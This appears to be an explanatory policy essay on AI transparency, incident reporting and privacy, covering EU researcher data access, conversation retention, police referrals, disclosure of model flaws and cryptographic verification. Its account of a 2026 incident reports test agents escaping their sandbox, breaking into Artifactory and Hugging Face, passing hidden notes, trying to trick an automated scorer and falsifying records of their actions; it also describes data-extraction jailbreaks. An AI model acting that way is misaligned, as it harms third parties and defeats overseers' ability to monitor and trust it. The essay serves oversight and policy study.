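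A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision, and for many American companies that country is Ireland. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data is necessary and proportionate, and be able to keep it secure. The project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections, or the measures a platform takes against them. Researchers must publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data, which may include data that is not public. This procedure has been available since October 29, 2025.

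The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to answer the research question, such as different data or a more secure setting. The coordinator then has another 15 days to decide.

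As in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the platform can't decide its own trade-secret objection. It has to persuade a regulator, and here it must also offer an alternative. The platform can't object on user-privacy grounds. The coordinator has to protect user privacy when deciding whether to approve the researcher and on what conditions, for example by requiring a secure computing environment.

The article only partly covers chatbots. It applies to a chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, to the extent that the chatbot contributes to the platform's risks. A standalone chatbot doesn't fit the legal definition of an online platform well, because platforms spread users' material to the public and most chatbot conversations are private. ChatGPT's search function could count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months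 to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

A service that reaches the threshold has the duty only once it is designated. If ChatGPT's designation covered only search, researchers might get data on how it selects news sources but not on how it talks to people who are suicidal. Legislators could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any chatbot with 45 million users in the EU.

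### Keeping conversations to detect misuse

Courts and researchers can only see conversations that a company has kept. Deleting conversations immediately would protect users from lawsuits, thieves and curious employees, but it would also destroy evidence of misuse. A company that deletes each request as soon as the model answers it will struggle to detect an attacker who splits a cyberattack into fifty harmless-looking requests over three weeks.

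How long companies keep conversations depends partly on the customer. OpenAI normally keeps requests that businesses send through its API for 30 days, but does not log them under its zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's 2025 consumer policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them, and to keep the scores from those systems for up to seven years.

Zero-retention contracts suit hospitals and law firms, which have their own duties of confidentiality. The developer can still run a filter while generating an answer, but it can't later investigate an attack that the filter missed. The buyers of these contracts are businesses, so individual users get the standard terms, which offer weaker privacy.

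A developer could offer zero retention only to customers whose identity it has checked, and keep a minimal record of each flagged request, such as the time, the account and the type of risk, but not the text. From these records, the developer could see, for example, that one account had triggered the poison filter 40 times in a week. It could then ask the customer to investigate, or suspend the account if it got no answer.

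Retention also creates pressure to let more people read the conversations. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 accusing OpenAI of letting outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The court has not yet ruled on the claim. A company that keeps conversations for safety should at least use them only for that purpose and tell users who may read them.

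### When companies tell the police

Police can demand user conversations with a warrant or another legal order. The harder decision for a company is whether to contact the police without being asked. Privacy laws often permit this in an emergency. Canada's federal law, for instance, allows a company to disclose personal information without consent when someone's life, health or security is threatened. But it doesn't require the company to do so, so in practice the company decides how serious a threat must be before it contacts the police.

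In August 2025, OpenAI said that its automated systems sent the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged violent content. Staff had discussed whether to contact the police, but the company concluded that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed these discussions ten days after the attack. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second account.

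In a letter to the Canadian government later that month, OpenAI described how it had changed its rules:

- Reviewers can refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time.
- They consult experts in mental health and behaviour about difficult cases.
- OpenAI would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.
- It would try harder to detect banned users who come back.

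OpenAI said it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new rules. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, so a referral might have given them an important warning or added little to what they already knew.

The older rule set too high a threshold for reporting users to the police. People who plan violence don't necessarily tell a chatbot the date, and a company that thinks an account is dangerous enough to ban has some reason to ask whether the person behind it is dangerous too. But lowering the threshold also means reporting more innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a billion users are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, the company reports 50 of them and one in a million of everyone else, or about 1,000 people who are planning nothing. Under a looser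 rule, it reports 90 of them and one in 100,000 of everyone else, or about 10,000. The company finds 40 more attackers under the looser rule, but it also gives the police the names of about 9,000 more innocent people, or 225 for each additional attacker.

Many people would accept that exchange if a referral meant a phone call from a trained officer, but fewer would if it meant an armed visit. The novelist in the invented case, who asked about poison for a plot, could be among the 9,000. People who fear their own violent thoughts may also stop discussing them with a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

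A company can limit the harm by requiring two reviewers to agree on each referral, sending the police only the passages that show the threat, and telling the user afterwards unless that would endanger someone. It should also publish how many people it refers each year and, where the police report back, how many warnings proved useful. Outsiders need these figures to judge whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low. In a country with very few referrals, even the total could identify someone, so the company could publish figures for larger regions or add a little noise.

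## Reporting incidents and flaws without arming attackers

A developer has to disclose when its model causes harm or its safeguards fail, but the laws on frontier AI mostly let it do so in confidence. Regulators need these reports quickly because the danger may still be spreading. But early reports are often incomplete, and publishing one could reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers or name a victim that is still securing its accounts.

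The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law on the grounds that publishing their contents could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident".

### Deadlines, recipients and what the public learns

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual totals from 2027 |
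| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual totals from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by default |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no exact deadlines. Those are in the Code and apply to companies that signed it.

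The deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't delay its report by investigating slowly. The EU Code's deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

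None of these rules gives the public a right to read individual reports. Officials in both states may share reports with other parts of government. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that New York's new office may also require developers to publish information after an incident. In the EU, Article 78 requires the AI Office to protect the confidential information it receives.

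The American definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers four events:

- someone steals or tampers with model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

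Suppose a user of the invented company's chatbot gets past the poison filter and kills one person with what he learns. The company would probably not have to report the death in California, because one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk and nobody lost control of the model. A signatory of the EU Code would have ten days to report it.

California's reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. The EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including an analysis of causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident data leave out useful but sensitive records, such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works). A confidential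 channel is a good way to collect those records, but California doesn't request them even though it promises confidentiality.

### Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw

An incident report tells a regulator what has already happened. Someone who finds a flaw that attackers may not have used yet normally follows a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder privately tells the software's maker about the flaw, with enough detail to reproduce it.
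2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two sides agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero allowed 90 days for many years, before the recent move to shorter periods.
3. The maker writes a fix, which the finder may test. Organisations that already know about the flaw can block the affected feature in the meantime.
4. The maker releases the fix with a public reference number, so that users can check whether they have installed it.
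5. The finder publishes the details, often after giving users some time to install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway.

The last step stops the maker from using confidentiality to avoid the work. It can also expose users to attack, so if the maker is making real progress, a finder should consider publishing only a warning and a way to reduce the risk.

OpenAI went through much of this procedure in July 2026, when its agents found flaws in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI reported one flaw to the program's maker, JFrog, on July 6 and blocked the affected routes on its own copy. Two days later, agents began using a separate, unknown flaw. On July 21, OpenAI publicly mentioned a flaw in third-party software without naming the product. It named Artifactory a week later. By the time it published a fuller technical account in August,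 it had helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and test fixes.

### When the flaw is in a model's behaviour

The procedure works less well when the flaw is a way of making a model misbehave. A model may answer the same message differently each time, so the finder has to report how often the attack works. A change to the model that reduces the success rate from 30% to 1% makes the attack less useful but doesn't remove the flaw, and a slightly different wording may restore the old rate.

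In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later. OpenAI could block that request, but the model still contained the memorised text, and a different request might extract it.

The same flaw may also affect models from several developers. In June 2024 Microsoft published an attack that had worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, after warning the other developers privately. Someone who finds a flaw and warns only one developer leaves the rest exposed, because that developer's fix or announcement may reveal the method. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a shared coordination centre that would pass such reports to every affected developer.

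A coordinator could send everyone the report on the same day and set a single publication date. It shouldn't wait until every developer has a fix, because one slow company could then keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Nor can anyone fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On the agreed date, the coordinator could publish the type of attack, the models affected and the success rates. It could share the attack's exact wording only with developers and the people testing their fixes. In the invented case, customers would learn that the poison filter was unreliable without seeing the phrases that defeat it.

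### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented incident that crossed company boundaries. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym, in an environment without direct internet access. Agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, then entered part of Hugging Face's systems using flaws there and access keys that people had left exposed online. The dates come mainly from reports the companies later published.

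| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test but let the test continue | Nothing |
| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken over Artifactory. They shut it down and resume cyber tests on July 7 | JFrog hears about one flaw |
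| July 11–13 | OpenAI does not notice its agents breaking into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops an intruder |
| July 16–17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to Hugging Face access keys that its agents had taken | Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of the keys |
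| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public learns who was behind the attack |
| August 5 | OpenAI says at a security conference that its agents had been passing notes for months | The public learns of earlier problems |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | METR publishes its own investigation |

Hugging Face's early announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was useful even though it was incomplete. It said the company had closed the route the attacker used, was still checking whether customer data was affected, and didn't know which model was involved. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access keys. The announcement prompted OpenAI to get in touch, at first only as a worried customer. If Hugging Face had told only a regulator, the two companies might have taken longer to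 realise they were investigating the same event.

OpenAI's first statement was prompt but left a flattering impression of the company. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on July 19, but according to OpenAI's August report, staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July. Those in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

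### What each organisation published and withheld

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares the main accounts. Hugging Face's technical report of late July included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page report was almost all text and covered events from May onwards. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, wrote a 91-page report that focused on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13 and why.

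The reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents from tampering with the scorer.

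| What readers did not get | Reason |
|---|---|
| Names of some other services whose accounts the agents used | METR left out services that nobody had publicly connected to the incident |
| Most of the agents' reasoning in their own words | OpenAI allowed METR 30 direct quotations, citing intellectual property |
| Some quantities, such as details of how long the transcripts were | Intellectual property |
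| The specific prompt, from OpenAI's report | OpenAI gave Forlini no explanation |

The case for withholding the services' names is strong. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly, and publishing their names could have drawn attackers to them without helping anyone else. The limit on quotations is harder to assess. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts, many of which readers could see only in paraphrase. METR marked each paraphrase, so readers can at least see where the wording isn't the agent's own.

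The agreed scope left more out of the report than the redactions did. METR could not examine the message boards that agents had used since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's response. Outsiders therefore had only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue on June 27. METR did report on some of the safeguards in October, when it published a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The test found several new vulnerabilities.

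### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident under the American state laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth requires the AI to have deceived its developer, and when they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

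METR's August findings strengthen the case that the fourth category applied. Agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small, successful falsifications. ExploitGym is meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably doesn't apply. But a lawyer could still dispute whether the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", the condition that Arnold and Llerena thought hardest to meet.

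If the break-in qualified and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, California's deadline was August 4. New York's would have been July 23 if its law had been in force. OpenAI told the public on July 21, before either date. But if the takeover of Artifactory that staff found on July 5 had itself been reportable, New York's deadline would have been July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

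A short report to an office in New York would probably not have prevented the attack. But someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether the takeover was serious and write down why, and people with the authority to stop the tests might then have learned of the agents' messages.

### Keeping companies and agencies from burying failures

A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that AI companies evaluate their own safety and decide which failures matter and what the public should know about them. Confidential reporting adds a regulator, but a regulator may also prefer silence, especially if it failed to act on a warning. There are several remedies, and the Hugging Face case shows roughly how much each could do.

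**Whistleblower protection** helps when a company doesn't report. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, if the employee reasonably believes the company has violated the act or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

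An engineer who noticed the agents' messages in May might not have qualified for SB 53's whistleblower protections, because training models is a different job from managing incident risk. California's general whistleblower law would still have protected the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but if the incident wasn't reportable, there may have been no breach. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law left out whistleblower protections. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

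**Anonymised statistics** work better for common incidents than for rare ones. A state report that mentioned an AI break-in at another company in July 2026 would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news, while readers would learn very little from a bare total of two or three incidents. The totals would be more useful if the law covered more events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but probably few of these would meet the legal definition.

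Arnold and Llerena would widen incident reporting to include unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. Companies could send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency. More reports would mean more work for the agency receiving them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. It lists how to triage that information among the choices the state must make early. A sensible first step would be to separate reports of a continuing danger, which somebody must act on that day, from those mainly useful for spotting patterns.

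**Later publication** most directly addresses the risk that an agency will withhold a report. OpenAI published its technical account 36 days after its first announcement, so a deadline of 60 days after an incident is under control seems realistic. The agency could extend the deadline for an unfixed flaw, but it should have to announce the extension and review it regularly. New York's new office could try this through its power to require publication after an incident. California would probably need new legislation.

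**Outside investigation** is the only one of these remedies that can test the company's explanation. On July 28, METR proposed that developers log cases in which agents act against human intentions, and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. The investigators would establish what the agents did and why, look for causes in their training, and judge whether the planned fixes would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. It agreed the next day to work at OpenAI, but that work was more limited.

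| What METR's proposal called for | What METR got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |

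The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that these agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' view of events, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied. A second investigation using another company's model would help check the findings.

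METR also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Arnold and Llerena identify the same problem with voluntary disclosure in general, because companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. According to Common Dreams, the two want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

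Members of Congress have taken some steps in this direction. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by October 1, IAPP reported. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes a bill by Rep. Nathaniel Moran that would require the most advanced developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A duty to report wouldn't by itself give anyone the staff or powers to investigate.

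A federal investigator could hide a failure too, particularly one that embarrassed another agency. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a public report on every investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board already does this for plane crashes. It often publishes preliminary facts within about a month and its conclusions about the cause much later. An investigator of AI incidents could do the same, leaving out unfixed flaws and victims' names until publishing them would no longer put anyone at risk.

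## Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

An investigator who publishes some facts now and the rest later needs to show that nobody rewrote the rest in the meantime, as does a developer that keeps its full risk report secret for years. Cryptography can show this with little computation. Other cryptographic methods take more computation but can prove something about a document, a model or a dataset without revealing it to the other party.

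### Fingerprinting a report on release day

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A hash commitment uses such a fingerprint to let someone commit to a text without revealing it.

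Suppose the invented company finishes its full risk report on the day it releases a new model:

1. It generates a random 256-bit number, puts it in front of the report's text, and hashes the two together.
2. It publishes the fingerprint with the redacted report, and also sends it somewhere it can't edit later, such as a regulator's website.
3. It keeps the full report and the random number secret.
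4. Two years later an auditor obtains both, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published fingerprint. If they match, the auditor has the text that the company fingerprinted on release day.

The random number stops readers from guessing the secret. Suppose the company has redacted a single figure, its estimate that AI has made research 1.97 times faster. Without the random number, a reader could fill the gap in the public text with every value from 1.00 to 3.00, hash all 201 versions and see which one matched the published hash. A laptop could do this in a fraction of a second. When the random number is included, the reader would also have to guess it, and it has far too many possible values for any computer to try.

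The company can go further by hashing each paragraph separately, each with its own random number. For a 400-paragraph report, the company publishes 400 fingerprints in order, then releases the random numbers for the 380 paragraphs in the public version. Readers can then confirm that those 380 match the full report and that 20 are missing. In 2025, readers had to rely on METR's statement that Anthropic had marked every cut. The company could also show a court one of the missing paragraphs later without revealing the other 19.

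In a hash commitment, a developer publishes a digital fingerprint of a text, which lets it keep the text secret now and still be held to it later. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but an Attorney General who obtains it after an accident may struggle to tell whether somebody has edited it. Checking the text against the published fingerprint would show whether it had changed, but the fingerprint can't tell readers today whether the model is safe. A dishonest company could also write two reports, publish a fingerprint of each, and later produce whichever looked better, so a regulator should accept only one fingerprint per report.

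### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

With a commitment alone, a company has to reveal the committed text to prove anything about it to an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove a statement about the text without revealing it.

A standard illustration involves two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind man. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them to a friend, who has to tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

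Proofs about AI models apply the same idea to arithmetic. The developer turns the model's calculation into a huge number of small equations, commits to the numbers in them, and answers random challenges that would almost certainly expose a false equation. In practice, a hash function generates the challenges, so the developer can produce the proof alone and hand it over as a file.

The developer holds the weights, and the checker holds the prompt, the reply, the proof and a commitment to the weights. If the proof is valid, the committed weights produced that reply, and the checker has learned nothing else about the weights. People call this provable inference, where inference means the work a model does when it answers.

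Such proofs remove one conflict between trade secrecy and transparency. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that an outside evaluator can't currently confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer serves to customers. If the developer committed to the weights before the test, customers could later check the replies they receive against the same commitment. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using such proofs to certify a private model's test results, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

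### FlashProve and its rivals

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best of them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with academic and industry collaborators. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. According to Pogorelec, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

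Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a competing system from the same month and compares the two in detail.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 32 billion |
| Overhead | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
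| Time to check on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead figures have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with fast commercial-style serving on eight GPUs, while Solberg compared Sable with its own serving software.

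The last two rows matter more for governance. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal a closed model, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models and auditors. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but proves less. By default it shows only that one token was the model's top choice after a given passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. According to Solberg, a reply that someone has cut short still passes FlashProve as a shorter reply. If a provider cut off the invented company's answer to the parent just before the advice to call an ambulance, the proof would not reveal the omission.

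FlashProve and Sable also both prove the behaviour of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the server's other work. The top token from FlashProve's version differed from the original model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text, and Sable's differed at 13.7%. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version or accept that some replies the original model did produce will fail verification.

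In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculation that the provider actually ran, allowing for rounding. The guarantee is weaker, because at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song can tighten the limit to 10%, but proving would then take 6.6 times as much work. Song also hasn't yet shown that the fastest version keeps the weights secret.

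An overhead of 72 times rules out proving every reply of a busy service, but a checker needs only a sample. Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day with the whole-number model and secretly swaps in a cheaper model for 1% of them. If checkers then demand proofs for 500 replies chosen at random, they have a 99.3% chance of selecting at least one swapped reply, and the proofs add less than 4% to the provider's computing bill. This assumes that requests are of similar length and that every swapped reply fails the check. The second assumption is optimistic when a proof covers one token, because a cheaper model will often choose the same token.

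Single-token proofs suit multiple-choice tests much better, since the answer is one letter. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 requests takes about 224 seconds. At that speed, a developer could prove its model's score on all 3,668 questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark in about nine and a half hours on one GPU. The proof would show the committed model's score, but not whether the developer had trained it to do badly on those questions.

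### Testing a private model in a secure enclave

With FlashProve, the person checking has to know the question. Evaluators who want to hide their questions from the developer, while the developer hides its weights from them, need another method, such as a secure enclave. This is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a key built in at the factory. People elsewhere can use this signature, called an attestation, to check which program is running before they send it any secrets.

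For a safety test, the developer submits its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions. A program that both have approved runs the test and releases only the agreed results. Both sides have to trust the chip running the program rather than a mathematical proof, but the test runs faster. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, cites a slowdown of less than 5%.

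They rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Each side supplied a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the original. Both sides then read and approved the program. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which people spent all but 1 minute and 11 seconds agreeing on what to run, with the remainder going to moving the data and running the test.

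Google DeepMind took part in the first such test with real secrets on both sides, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced in August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest in a family that Google released in 2025. The evaluators ran two tests:

- AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate. This benchmark measures how often a model gives unsafe answers on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm.
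- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes as focused on eliciting harmful content in Singapore's context.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses. Google's announcement gives no scores, so the pilot is better evidence that the procedure works than that the model is safe. The procedure does let evaluators keep held-out questions hidden from the developer, although they normally have to send those questions to the developer's own servers.

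The enclave ran on Google's cloud, so the company under test also controlled the building that housed the chip. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company described a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation that makes an ordinary, readable computer look like an enclave. Nothing suggests that Google did this. For a test with more at stake, the two sides should put the hardware in a data centre that neither controls, which Trask and colleagues' design allows.

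Developers and evaluators also have to negotiate when they use enclaves. A malicious test program could hide pieces of the weights in its output, so the developer has to read the program first, which may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator in the 2024 rehearsal could also see the model's full architecture, which many developers treat as a trade secret.

### Auditing private data without reading it

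A simpler arrangement needs no special chip. The auditor writes a program, the data owner runs it on its own machines, and the auditor receives only the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how outside researchers used OpenMined's software this way in 2023 to study viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion without seeing it.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes an audit that used this method to check whether a private training dataset, hosted by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, gave a model access to dangerous knowledge about specific biological agents. Published summaries of training data are a poor way to answer this question. The auditor had no direct access to the text, and the agents were stand-ins for more dangerous ones. A safety researcher could ask a developer to run the same kind of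 search to confirm that it had removed such material. The researcher would have to trust the developer to search the complete dataset, unless the developer had committed to the data before training and could prove that it used the same data for training and for the search.

Even an accurate result can expose someone if it is detailed enough, so when an auditor asks many questions about user conversations, the answers may still need added noise, as in differential privacy.

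### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a company proves that its filter blocked 98% of 10,000 dangerous requests. The proof shows that a particular program, run on particular inputs, produced that number. Even a valid proof doesn't rule out that the company wrote easy requests itself, or ran the test on twenty sets of requests and proved only the best result. The 2% that got through might also include complete instructions for making a poison.

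Missing inputs are the hardest problem because the company may not know about them. For example, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms that lacked bioweapon filters in its February 2026 Risk Report. A valid proof that every conversation in Anthropic's chosen records had passed through the filters could still have missed the contractors' conversations.

The same gap affects proposals to use these methods in international agreements. A government might want evidence that a data centre is only running approved models and not training new ones. FlashProve can show what some chips did, but not that there were no other chips. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes that a scheme to verify such an agreement also needs measures to account for undeclared computation.

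Part of the solution is to keep the company from choosing the inputs. An evaluator can choose the test questions after the company has committed to its model's weights. The company can fingerprint its logs every hour as it records them, before anyone knows which hours will matter. An auditor can then compare the number of logged requests with billing records. People still have to decide which question to ask and what the answer means.

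The proof system may also contain mistakes. The FlashProve team used Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify the protocol's main guarantees. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the software match. Somebody has to compare them by hand, so most users will rely on experts here too.

### Whether laws or companies accept proofs

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU accepts a cryptographic proof in place of a document that a developer must publish or hand over, and no frontier developer's policy appears to either. FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic tested on another company's model, and Google describes its enclave test as a pilot. The closest step to official acceptance is a research collaboration between NIST and OpenMined, which is meant to inform voluntary standards for evaluating AI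 with sensitive data.

Some existing laws would allow companies to give access through these methods. A platform that objects to a researcher's request under the EU's Digital Services Act has to propose an alternative, and it could offer to run the researcher's program in an enclave. An Illinois auditor could ask a developer to prove that the model described in its risk assessment was the one it served to customers. In both cases the proof would let outsiders check more, and the company would still have to disclose everything it was already required to.

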